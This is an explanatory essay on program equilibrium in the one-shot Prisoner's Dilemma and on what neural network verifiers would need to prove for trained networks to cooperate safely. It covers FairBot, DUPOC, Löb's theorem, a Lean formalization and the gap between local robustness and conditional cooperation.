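# What neural network verifiers can certify, and what program equilibrium would need them to certify

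## Background: games between readable programs, and proofs about networks

Program equilibrium is a concept from game theory for games in which each player submits a computer program to play on their behalf, and every program can read the others before it acts. Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that aims to prove mathematical statements about what a trained neural network will do. The two subjects meet when the programs in the game are neural networks, because some programs cooperate only if there is a proof of how the other program will behave.

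### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R. If both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation payoff T and the cooperator receives the "sucker" payoff S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game as a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. The usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used them in the computer tournaments he began in 1979, and *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) calls them conventional. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

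| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so the row player doesn't need to guess what the column player will do, or even assume that the column player is rational. The column player can reason the same way. Both therefore defect and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

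Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Promising to cooperate does not help, because the player who promised still prefers 5 to 3. Playing many rounds can help, since players can punish a defection in later rounds, but this game is played only once. The players lack a way to make one player's choice depend on the other's.

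### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, provided that way by changing what the players choose. Each player submits a program, and a computer runs the programs to determine the players' moves. Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. A player can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program has the same text as its own, and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, named this program CliqueBot, and they credit Howard and McAfee with describing it before Tennenholtz did.

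A program equilibrium is a pair of programs, each able to read the other, such that neither player gains by submitting a different program. Two CliqueBots form one. Each compares the two files, finds them identical and cooperates, so each player receives 3. If one player submits anything else, even the same program with one extra space, the comparison fails and the other player's CliqueBot defects. The player who deviated then receives 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both less than 3.

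The payoffs are the same as before and the players are just as selfish, but nobody who faces CliqueBot can get the payoff of 5. Getting it requires defecting against a program that cooperates, and CliqueBot cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with a counterpart that defects against it, and CliqueBot has this property. The argument assumes that the file a counterpart reads is the program the computer then runs.

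Readable programs allow cooperation but don't guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that two programs that ignore their input and always defect also form a program equilibrium, because no reply to a program that always defects earns more than 1. More generally, Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can yield any payoffs that the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least their threat point. A player's threat point is the most that player can secure when all the others act to hold their payoff down, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The construction is the same as CliqueBot's, but with a punishment in place of plain defection. Everyone submits the same text, and the programs punish whoever submits a different one.

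The weakness of this approach is that it compares program texts. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" because it defects against a program that behaves identically but is formatted differently or written in another language. If two teams each wrote a CliqueBot in good faith but named one variable differently, the programs would defect against each other and each team would get 1. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe Tennenholtz's equilibria in general as "very brittle". A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but then somebody has to decide in advance which programs deserve cooperation, because the program only checks the list. Barasz and colleagues raise this objection, and it seems decisive for any setting in which strangers write the programs.

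One alternative is to run the counterpart's program and see what it does. If both programs do that naively, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. CliqueBot's one real advantage is that comparing two files always finishes. Another alternative is to reason about the counterpart's behaviour without running it. FairBot cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its counterpart cooperates with it. DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a limit on the length of the proofs it searches. Both can cooperate with programs they have never seen before, but only if there is a proof to find. That requirement is much harder to meet when the counterpart is a neural network than when it is ten lines of code.

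### What it means to prove something about a network

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) begins with a very small network that takes one number x, computes 2x + 1, and replaces the result with 0 if it is negative. Its output is max(0, 2x + 1). The function max(0, ·) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Larger networks repeat these two steps many times. Each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a ReLU to the result. Training sets the weights and biases. They are fixed after training, so anyone who has them can compute the network's exact output for any input.

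So a network can be as readable as any other program, and Duclaux and colleagues include model weights among what can serve as a program in these games. But CliqueBot's defect is worse for networks. Swapping two neurons within a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the file but not the function. Two separately trained networks will practically never have identical weights, even if they behave alike, so cooperation between networks from different developers has to depend on what the networks compute.

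A claim about all of a network's outputs can pass several tests and still be false, whereas a proof covers every input the claim is about. For example, Albarghouthi's small network returns 0, 1 and 2 at x = −1, 0 and 0.5, which is consistent with the claim that its output never exceeds 2 when x is between −1 and 1. But at x = 0.75 the output is 2.5. We can prove that the output never exceeds 3 on this range. If x is between −1 and 1, then 2x + 1 is between −1 and 3, and the ReLU maps that to a number between 0 and 3. This argument covers infinitely many inputs at once.

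A proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved. In 1949 Alan Turing could prove a small program correct because it computed the factorial of a number, which has a mathematical definition, but nobody has such a definition of a picture of a cat. Albarghouthi concludes that full correctness is out of reach for most networks, but that we can still state particular properties a network should have. Such a statement is called a specification, and it usually combines a condition P on the input with a condition Q on the output. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe the task as deciding whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every input x, where f is the network. For a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions, one specification is that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly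 ahead and approaching.

### One image, and all images

The property that researchers study most is robustness, and an image classifier shows what it amounts to. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits. Its input is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, hence 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and its output is ten scores, one for each digit. The digit with the highest score is the network's answer. Take one particular image x₀ to which the network answers "7", and choose a small number ε, say 0.02. The network is locally robust at x₀ if it gives the same answer for every image x in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε:

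for every x, if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for each pixel i, then N(x) = N(x₀),

where N(x) stands for the network's answer to x. To prove this, one has to show that the score for "7" stays above the nine other scores on the whole set. Testing cannot exhaust the set. Even if each pixel could take only three values (slightly darker, unchanged, slightly lighter), there would be more than 10³⁷⁴ images to try.

This is the standard kind of problem in the field. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a contest problem with a digit classifier, one input image, a value of ε and a time limit.

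Local robustness requires only that a network's answers near an input agree with one another, not that they are correct, so a network that consistently reads a 7 as a 1 satisfies it too. A proof for one image also does not establish robustness at another, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) warned in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. The common practice is to repeat the proof around each image in a test set and report how many succeed. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, treat this as an estimate that helps designers compare networks but guarantees nothing about images outside the set.

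A global property, by contrast, is a specification that covers the whole input space. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) makes the same distinction, describing local specifications as applying only to small regions around known inputs. Requiring local robustness at every input is not a sensible global property. It would force the network to give a 7 and a 1 the same answer, because one image can be turned into the other in steps of less than 0.02 per pixel, and no step may change the answer. Katz and colleagues therefore define global robustness in terms of scores. Whenever two images differ by at most ε in each pixel, each of the ten scores must differ by less than some fixed amount δ. Neither image is fixed in advance, so a proof has to cover two runs of the network at once. This is much harder, and Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report that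 tools for global robustness cannot handle networks as large as tools for local robustness can.

### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to prove that the network has the specified property. It can report that the property holds, produce a counterexample, or give up. For the digit network, a counterexample would be an image within ε of x₀ that the network does not classify as a 7, which anyone can check by running the network once. A report that the property holds is harder to check, so it matters a lot whether the verifier is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved.

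A verifier based on a sound method can still give wrong results if its software has bugs. The competition rules that Ladner and colleagues describe award 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for a wrong one. But the organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand, and when tools disagree they ask for a valid counterexample. If a verifier wrongly reports a proof and nobody finds a counterexample, the error can go unnoticed. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this problem with test cases that contain deliberately planted counterexamples, which are not disclosed to the verifier.

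Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or finds a counterexample, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. An incomplete verifier is faster because it replaces the network's exact behaviour with an approximation that is easier to compute. It can still be sound, because if the approximation satisfies the specification, so does the network. If the approximation doesn't, the verifier may return "unknown", and it will do so for some robust networks.

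In the Prisoner's Dilemma, unsoundness does more harm than incompleteness. Suppose an agent cooperates whenever a verifier reports that its counterpart will cooperate. If the verifier is unsound and wrongly reports this of a defector, the agent receives 0. Barasz and colleagues' proof that FairBot is unexploitable likewise assumes that its proof system proves only true things. If the verifier is incomplete, it may return "unknown" about two agents that would each cooperate given a proof that the other will. Both then defect and receive 1 each instead of 3.

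Soundness and completeness describe how well a verifier settles a given statement. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) observes that most existing work verifies local robustness, which means that a network's answer is stable near a chosen input. Cooperation between readable agents depends instead on how an agent treats every counterpart it might meet. How do these two guarantees differ, and which of the differences could larger computers, better verifiers or AI-written proofs remove?

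## What proof-based cooperation needs to have proved

FairBot looks for its proof of cooperation in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Those axioms mention only numbers, but programs and proofs are texts, and we can encode any text as a number. Peano Arithmetic can therefore express and prove statements about programs, and even about proofs. In pseudocode, the program of Barasz and colleagues is:

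```
FairBot(counterpart):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves "counterpart cooperates with FairBot":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

FairBot's text refers to FairBot, which is harmless, because a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text.

FairBot defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, because that is easy to prove. Barasz and colleagues consider the second result a flaw, since FairBot gets only 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. They also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its counterpart cooperates with it and that its counterpart defects against DefectBot.

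When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This outcome is hard to predict, because each program cooperates only on proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. Most people conclude that both proof searches fail and both programs defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report that about 95% of some 100 computer science students and faculty gave this answer for the version with limited proof length, after five minutes of discussion in small groups.

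### The argument from Löb's theorem

Take two FairBots, which may be written in different programming languages, and name them FairBot 1 and FairBot 2.

1. If there is a proof that FairBot 2 cooperates, FairBot 1 cooperates, and vice versa. This follows from the code, and Peano Arithmetic can prove it.
2. Suppose there were a proof that both cooperate. It would also give a proof that each one does, so both searches would succeed and both programs would cooperate. In short, if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate. Peano Arithmetic can prove this conditional too. Nothing so far assumes that such a proof exists.
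3. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that whenever Peano Arithmetic proves "if X has a proof, then X is true", it also proves X. Let X be "both FairBots cooperate". Then there is a proof that both cooperate.
4. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" only when it can prove X. This is surprising because the statement sounds safe to assert for any X. For example, if Peano Arithmetic could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1.

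In symbols, ⊢ X means that Peano Arithmetic proves X, and □X is the sentence of arithmetic which states that X has a proof. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The derivation by Barasz and colleagues comes down to four lines:

- ⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B (from the code)
- ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) (a proof of both gives a proof of each)
- ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) (from the two lines above)
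- ⊢ A ∧ B (by Löb's theorem)

The proof of Löb's theorem itself avoids the apparent regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose ⊢ □X → X. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then X". For the two FairBots, Ψ would be "if this sentence has a proof, then both cooperate". Then:

1. ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → X), by construction.
2. ⊢ □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □X). If Ψ has a proof, so does the conditional in line 1, and we can combine a proof of a conditional with a proof of its first half.
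3. ⊢ □Ψ → □□Ψ. If Ψ has a proof, then checking that proof step by step proves that it has one.
4. ⊢ □Ψ → □X, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □Ψ → X, from line 4 and the assumption that ⊢ □X → X.
6. ⊢ Ψ, because line 5 is what Ψ amounts to.
7. ⊢ □Ψ, because lines 1 to 6 are a proof of Ψ.
8. ⊢ X, from lines 5 and 7.

Two FairBots cooperate rather than defect because a proof of cooperation triggers their action. Critch and colleagues also study CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which defects if it finds a proof that its counterpart defects and otherwise cooperates. The same argument, with cooperation and defection swapped, shows that two CUPODs defect against each other if they can search long enough proofs, even though CUPOD sounds more generous than FairBot.

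### The proof limit k

Nobody can run FairBot as written. If the counterpart defects, there is no proof to find and the search never ends. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gave a version that always stops, and a journal version of the paper followed in 2019. This is the program that Critch and colleagues call DUPOC:

```
DUPOC(k)(counterpart):
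    for each text of at most k characters:
        if the text proves "counterpart cooperates with DUPOC(k)":
            cooperate and stop
    defect
```

The limit k counts characters rather than lines, because one line of a proof can be arbitrarily long. If k is too small for any relevant proof, DUPOC defects against everyone, including CooperateBot and its own copies. Critch and colleagues point out that CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot and gets the sucker payoff, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into 10 characters. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

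When DUPOC(k) meets a copy of itself, raising the limit k also changes the statement it has to prove, since "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)" contains the number k. The proof gets longer as k rises, but much more slowly than k does. Writing k in binary takes only about log₂ k digits, which is 30 for a billion, and most of the proof is the same for every k, so the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough.

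Critch made this precise with a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Here □ₖX means "X has a proof of at most k characters", and p(k) is a statement about the number k. If the proof system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a threshold k̂ above which it proves p(k) for every k. For DUPOC, p(k) is "two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate", and this condition for p(k) again follows from the code.

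The bounded theorem needs one more assumption, about line 3 of Löb's proof. Critch writes E(n) for an upper limit on the length of a proof that a given n-character proof exists. The argument applies E to proofs of length on the order of log k, and it works if the result stays well below k. Critch expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems, and Critch and colleagues assumed that it was.

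Duclaux and colleagues removed the assumption. They proved that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough for one specific proof system, so a threshold exists, but they did not compute it. Their bound is unlikely to yield a practical value, because (log₂ k)¹⁶ is larger than k until k reaches about 3 × 10³², even ignoring all constants. The true threshold may be far lower. Levine lists finding an explicit one as an open problem. Until somebody solves it, the theorem guarantees that DUPOC cooperates with its copy for large enough k, but a programmer cannot use it to choose k.

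A short proof can still take very long to find. Critch and colleagues illustrate the search with a program that goes through all texts in alphabetical order. With 100 printable characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of length 50 alone, so this search is hopeless. But the theorem does not depend on the search order. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second, because checking a proof is fast. A developer who already has a proof could therefore supply it and spare everyone the search.

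DUPOC also cooperates with programs that are not copies of it. Critch proved this for any two agents that each cooperate whenever a proof of the other's cooperation exists within their limit. Their code and limits may differ, as long as both limits are large enough. But each agent's limit must grow with the length of the other's code, which matters little for ten-line programs but a great deal for networks with billions of weights.

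### The theory in Lean

Even experts can misjudge these programs. Critch and colleagues describe one, DIMCID, that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my counterpart defects", and otherwise cooperates. They state that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large k, it defects against everyone. If DIMCID finds a proof of the conditional, it defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the conditional is true whatever the counterpart does. The conditional is therefore true if it has a proof, so by Löb's theorem it has one, and DIMCID defects.

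Duclaux and colleagues formalized the whole theory in Lean 4, a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months. About 96,000 of those lines prove the bound on E(n). A reader who trusts Lean's checker and an existing library of mathematical logic needs to read only ten definitions to know what the theorems assert.

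Twelve programs can form 78 pairs, counting each program with itself, and the Lean proofs settle the outcome of 69. These are five of DUPOC's matches, with both programs using the same k where they have a limit:

| Counterpart | DUPOC's move | Counterpart's move | Holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | cooperate | cooperate | all large k |
| DefectBot | defect | defect | every k |
| DUPOC | cooperate | cooperate | all large k |
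| CUPOD | defect | cooperate | every k |
| CupodTrollBot | undecided | cooperate | all large k |

When DUPOC plays CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Critch and colleagues had conjectured this result, but it remained an open problem. They saw how a proof might go, since CUPOD is DUPOC with the two moves exchanged. But the words "cooperate" and "defect" also occur in the proofs that the programs search, and exchanging them there might turn a short proof into a long one. Duclaux and colleagues chose a proof system that rules this out. Its axioms treat the symbols for the two moves alike, and every symbol counts as one towards the length of a proof. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of the same length, so DUPOC and CUPOD make opposite moves against each other. DUPOC must be the one that defects, because it never cooperates with a defector.

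With the usual payoffs, DUPOC gets 5 in this match and CUPOD gets 0. CUPOD cooperates, but no proof of that fits within k characters. It cooperates because its search finds nothing, and a proof that a search will find nothing can be longer than the search's length limit.

The same difficulty leaves all nine pairs undecided. CupodTrollBot, for example, looks for a proof that its counterpart is CUPOD, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC it finds none and cooperates. DUPOC would cooperate too only if a proof of at most k characters showed that a search through all proofs of at most k characters fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof this short would settle an open problem in logic, namely whether a system can prove in about n symbols that none of its proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Critch and colleagues had already observed that DUPOC rewards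 only cooperation it can verify, so it would not reward an agent made of "spaghetti code". DUPOC also fails to reward CUPOD, even though CUPOD's code is as short and clear as DUPOC's.

### What an equilibrium with mutual cooperation requires

Suppose two players submit programs p₁ and p₂, and the programs cooperate, so each player gets 3. As with CliqueBot, player 1 gains by switching to another program q only if q defects and p₂ still cooperates with it. Switching is therefore pointless for player 1 exactly when p₂ is unexploitable, and for player 2 exactly when p₁ is. Writing p(q) for the move that p makes after reading q, and C for cooperation, the pair is a program equilibrium with mutual cooperation if and only if:

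1. p₁(p₂) = C and p₂(p₁) = C.
2. For every program q, if p₁(q) = C then q(p₁) = C, and if p₂(q) = C then q(p₂) = C.

Requirement 1 concerns a single pair of programs, while requirement 2 concerns every program that anyone could submit. Two CooperateBots meet only requirement 1, and two DefectBots meet only requirement 2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses the same reasoning to show that DUPOC forms a cooperative equilibrium with PrudentBot, and also with a program that usually simulates its counterpart and copies the result. In each case, the best reply earns only the payoff from mutual cooperation.

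Neither requirement includes conditional cooperation, the property that an agent cooperates whenever its counterpart does. DUPOC lacks this property, since it defects against CUPOD. No agent can be sure of both having the property and being unexploitable, because a counterpart might work out the agent's move and make the opposite one.

Proving requirement 1 for two FairBots needs Löb's theorem, but requirement 2 has a short proof. FairBot's code contains one instruction to cooperate, which it reaches only after finding a proof that its counterpart cooperates. If the proof system is sound, the counterpart does cooperate. This argument covers infinitely many programs, including ones nobody has written yet, without any analysis of q. The same argument holds for DUPOC at every k.

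They do depend on trusting the proof system, and FairBot's own proof system cannot justify that trust. For FairBot, "if FairBot cooperates with q, then q cooperates with FairBot" means "if there is a proof that q cooperates, then q cooperates". By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can prove this only for q whose cooperation it can prove anyway. It cannot even prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues show that adding the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent is enough to prove this. Almost no mathematician doubts that axiom, so requirement 2 is very easy for FairBot to meet.

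### When the agent is a trained network

Suppose the agent is a trained network N that does no proof search. N takes an encoding of its counterpart, such as the counterpart's code or weights, and outputs a score for each of the two moves. It makes the move with the higher score. Duclaux and colleagues leave extending their work from small programs to large neural networks for future research, but the two requirements already determine what someone would have to prove.

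Requirement 1 becomes easier. We can find out whether two such networks cooperate by running each once on the encoding of the other. A single pass through a network of fixed size takes a fixed number of steps, so there is no regress and no need for Löb's theorem. The theorem would not help anyway, because it needs the conditional "if there is a proof that the counterpart cooperates, then N cooperates", and nothing in N's weights makes that true. Critch and colleagues suggest that their results might extend to agents that do not use formal logic, as long as those agents can represent chains of reasoning and refer to the resources each chain uses. It may be reasonable to expect those abilities of a very general reasoner, but not of a network that only computes two scores.

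Requirement 2 becomes far harder because N has no single instruction to cooperate that we could trace back to a condition. Whether N cooperates depends on all its weights, which were trained to do well against the programs N faced. If N faced a million programs in training and none exploited it, we have tested it only against those million. A player who wants the payoff of 5 needs only one program that N mistakes for a cooperator, and can study N's weights to find it.

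| | Two DUPOCs | Two trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirement 1: the pair cooperates** | Each program finds a proof about the other | Anyone runs each network once |
| **Requirement 2: neither is exploitable** | Follows from a few lines of code and a sound proof system | Each developer has to prove it about a trained function |

Suppose developer A submits a network and developer B can submit anything. If B exploits A's network, A gets 0, so A needs a proof of requirement 2 before submitting it. B does not need that proof to decide what to submit, because B can look for an exploit instead. An outsider who wants to predict that both sides will cooperate, such as the operator of a marketplace for AI agents, needs the proof for both networks.

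If B submits DUPOC, cooperation also requires a proof that A's network cooperates with DUPOC. That proof can be a written record of one pass through the network, but it would be long. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and that sentence has to spell out the program it is about. Spelling out a network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits, so DUPOC's k would have to be larger than that. Even then, the pair would be an equilibrium only if A's network were unexploitable, because otherwise B could replace DUPOC with a program that exploits it.

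A could avoid proving requirement 2 about the network by putting the network inside a small program that works like DUPOC. The combined agent cooperates only if the network recommends it and a checker accepts a proof that the counterpart cooperates. Requirement 2 then follows from the outer program, whatever the network does. If B does the same, each side must show that its network recommends cooperating with this particular counterpart, which takes one pass through each network. Löb's argument should then work for a large enough k.

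This works because the Prisoner's Dilemma consists of a single move, which the outer program controls. Outside the textbook game, cooperating usually means behaving in a certain way across many situations. Two networks that steer aircraft cooperate if each gives way in every encounter where it should, and the outer program cannot guarantee that by checking one recommendation. "The counterpart cooperates" is then a statement about a trained function's outputs for every input in a large set. B's agent cannot cooperate without a proof of that statement about A's network, and A must supply the proof.

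## Writing "cooperates whenever the counterpart does" as a specification

To meet the two equilibrium requirements, an agent need only cooperate with one known partner. A developer who doesn't know the partner in advance will want an agent that cooperates whenever its counterpart does. This is the conditional cooperation property, and its formula looks much like the one for local robustness. Let q be any program the other player could submit, N(q) the agent's move after reading q, and q(N) the move q makes after reading the agent.

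- Local robustness at x₀: for every image x, if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for each pixel i, then N(x) = N(x₀).
- Conditional cooperation: for every program q, if q(N) = C, then N(q) = C.

| | Local robustness | Conditional cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs covered** | Images close to x₀ | Every program the other player could submit |
| **Condition** | No pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε | q cooperates after reading N |
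| **Conclusion** | N gives the same answer as for x₀ | N cooperates |

The conclusions are equally simple, since each requires one of the network's scores to stay above the rest. The difficulty lies in the other two rows. The images close to x₀ form a box, with lower and upper limits for each of 784 pixels, while the programs have no such limits. Checking the condition takes 784 subtractions for an image, but for a program it requires finding out what the program does when it reads N, which no algorithm can do for every program. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, point out that the related question of whether two programs behave alike is also undecidable.

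The condition also contains N itself, because the counterpart reads N before it moves. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) trains networks to satisfy specifications of the usual form, P(x) implies Q(f(x)). The network f can appear in Q but not in P, and P can only set constant limits on each input, which suits a controller that reads speeds and distances. With N in the condition, every repair to N changes what has to be proved, whereas retraining a digit classifier doesn't change which images are close to x₀. Suppose a developer finds a cooperator against which N defects, and retrains N. Every counterpart now reads different weights, so some may switch from cooperating to defecting, or the reverse.

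To protect N, the condition has to be about N. If we tested the counterpart on some other agent instead, a counterpart that treats the two differently could exploit N. An example entry in the rules of the *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament* runs the counterpart on a program that always cooperates, and cooperates if the counterpart does. But a counterpart can cooperate with that program and still defect against the entry. Barasz and colleagues describe a more careful version, JustBot, which cooperates with whoever cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with agents whose text exactly matches FairBot's exploits JustBot.

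### A counterpart that does the opposite

Conditional cooperation alone is easy to satisfy, because CooperateBot satisfies it. The natural goal is to combine it with being unexploitable:

for every program q, N(q) = C if and only if q(N) = C.

No agent satisfies this against all programs. Consider a contrarian that runs its counterpart and then makes the opposite move:

```
Contrarian(counterpart):
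    run counterpart on the text of Contrarian
    if it cooperates:
        defect
    else:
        cooperate
```

If N cooperates with Contrarian, Contrarian defects and N is exploited, getting 0. If N defects, Contrarian cooperates, so N has defected against a cooperator. Either way the two moves differ, but the formula requires them to be equal. Better training or a larger network doesn't help, because the argument applies to any N that finishes when it reads Contrarian, and a network of fixed size always does. Anyone who can run N once can build Contrarian and run it against N.

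Duclaux and colleagues proved a closely related result. The symmetry that makes DUPOC and CUPOD move in opposite ways applies to every program in their language. Each program therefore either loses to its mirror image, the same program with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, or defects while the mirror image cooperates. Unlike Contrarian, the mirror image doesn't have to run its counterpart. Two Contrarians would run each other forever, so a tournament might ban Contrarian. The two-way property would still fail, because CUPOD always finishes.

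Their theorem covers programs built from fixed moves, simulations and proof searches, but does not carry over directly to networks. We could swap N's two output scores to get a network N′, but N would then read the weights of N′ and might respond to them differently than to its own. The simulating version is the one that works for networks.

The underlying argument is older and more general. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009), a paper on a puzzle in which someone has predicted a player's choice, credits Binder and Wolpert with proving that any prediction algorithm must fail on at least one task. Barasz and colleagues use a similar construction to show that no agent does best against every counterpart, because for any agent X there is a program that cooperates with everyone except X.

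If a is N's move and b is the counterpart's, the two-way property requires a = b, and Contrarian requires a ≠ b. Van der Hoek and colleagues studied programs that directly contain conditions like "his program, run against mine, cooperates", and looked for coherent outcomes, in which every move fits the conditions in the programs. Two agents that each copy the other have two coherent outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, while an agent that copies and one that does the opposite have none. Barasz and colleagues note that conditions that may have several solutions or none do not amount to an algorithm.

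N and Contrarian are in effect playing Matching Pennies, an example in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The usual solution is for both to choose at random. If N and Contrarian each flipped a fair coin, they would cooperate with equal probability, which satisfies a probabilistic version of the property. But N would still get the sucker payoff in a quarter of the games, so randomizing doesn't provide the protection that made the property worth having.

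### What DUPOC has instead

DUPOC defects against Contrarian, whatever DUPOC's limit k is. Suppose DUPOC found a proof that Contrarian cooperates. DUPOC would then cooperate, Contrarian would defect, and the proof system would have proved something false. If the proof system is sound, no such proof exists within the limit. DUPOC therefore defects, and Contrarian cooperates after running DUPOC's entire search. DUPOC gets 5 and Contrarian gets 0.

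So Contrarian cooperates with DUPOC, and a record of DUPOC's failed search proves this, but that proof is longer than k. Duclaux and colleagues show the same effect with a program called AntiBot, which plays against a copy of itself and cooperates exactly when it finds a proof of at most k symbols that it defects. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So no such proof exists, and AntiBot defects as a result.

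The result is the same if the agent searches for a proof of a conditional statement instead. Critch and colleagues define CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my counterpart cooperates". This is closer to what we mean by conditional cooperation, and CIMCIC is unexploitable and cooperates with both DUPOC and its own copies. But it also defects against Contrarian, because if it found such a proof, it would cooperate and Contrarian would defect, which again contradicts soundness.

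The property that DUPOC does have is weaker:

for every program q, if □ₖ(q(DUPOC(k)) = C), then DUPOC(k) cooperates with q.

The condition now depends on whether a short proof of the counterpart's cooperation exists, rather than on the cooperation itself, and a computer can settle that in a finite number of steps. The drawback is that some cooperators, such as CUPOD and Contrarian, get nothing for cooperating. Levine notes that the test is binary, so a proof one character over the limit counts the same as no proof.

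For a trained network, this suggests splitting the two-way property into two requirements. The network can and should be unexploitable for every q, but it can be required to cooperate only with a stated class of counterparts, such as those that supply a short proof. N loses nothing by defecting against Contrarian, since it gets 5 and would get 0 by cooperating. The class can't be empty, though, because a network that always defects is also unexploitable and would then meet the specification.

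### A network that reads two numbers

A small example shows how far local robustness is from either half. Suppose two numbers between 0 and 1, d₁ and d₂, describe each counterpart completely, so the possible counterparts fill a unit square. A counterpart cooperates when d₁ ≥ d₂. The network is a single neuron that computes d₁ − d₂ − 0.1 and cooperates when the result is at least 0, that is, when d₁ − d₂ ≥ 0.1.

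The network cooperates with the counterpart at (0.9, 0.1). If each number changes by at most 0.2, then d₁ is at least 0.7 and d₂ is at most 0.3, so d₁ − d₂ is at least 0.4 and the network still cooperates. This proves local robustness at (0.9, 0.1) with radius 0.2. Any radius up to 0.35 also works.

The counterpart at (0.50, 0.45) cooperates, because 0.50 ≥ 0.45. The difference is only 0.05, so the network defects, and conditional cooperation fails. The same happens throughout the strip where the difference is at least 0 but below 0.1. This strip makes up 9.5% of the square and contains 19% of the cooperators.

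The network is locally robust at (0.50, 0.45) too. If each number changes by at most 0.02, the difference is at most 0.09 and the network still defects. So a developer could prove robustness at the point where conditional cooperation fails. The proof would not reveal the failure, because local robustness only involves comparing the network's moves with one another, and checking conditional cooperation requires comparing them with the counterpart's.

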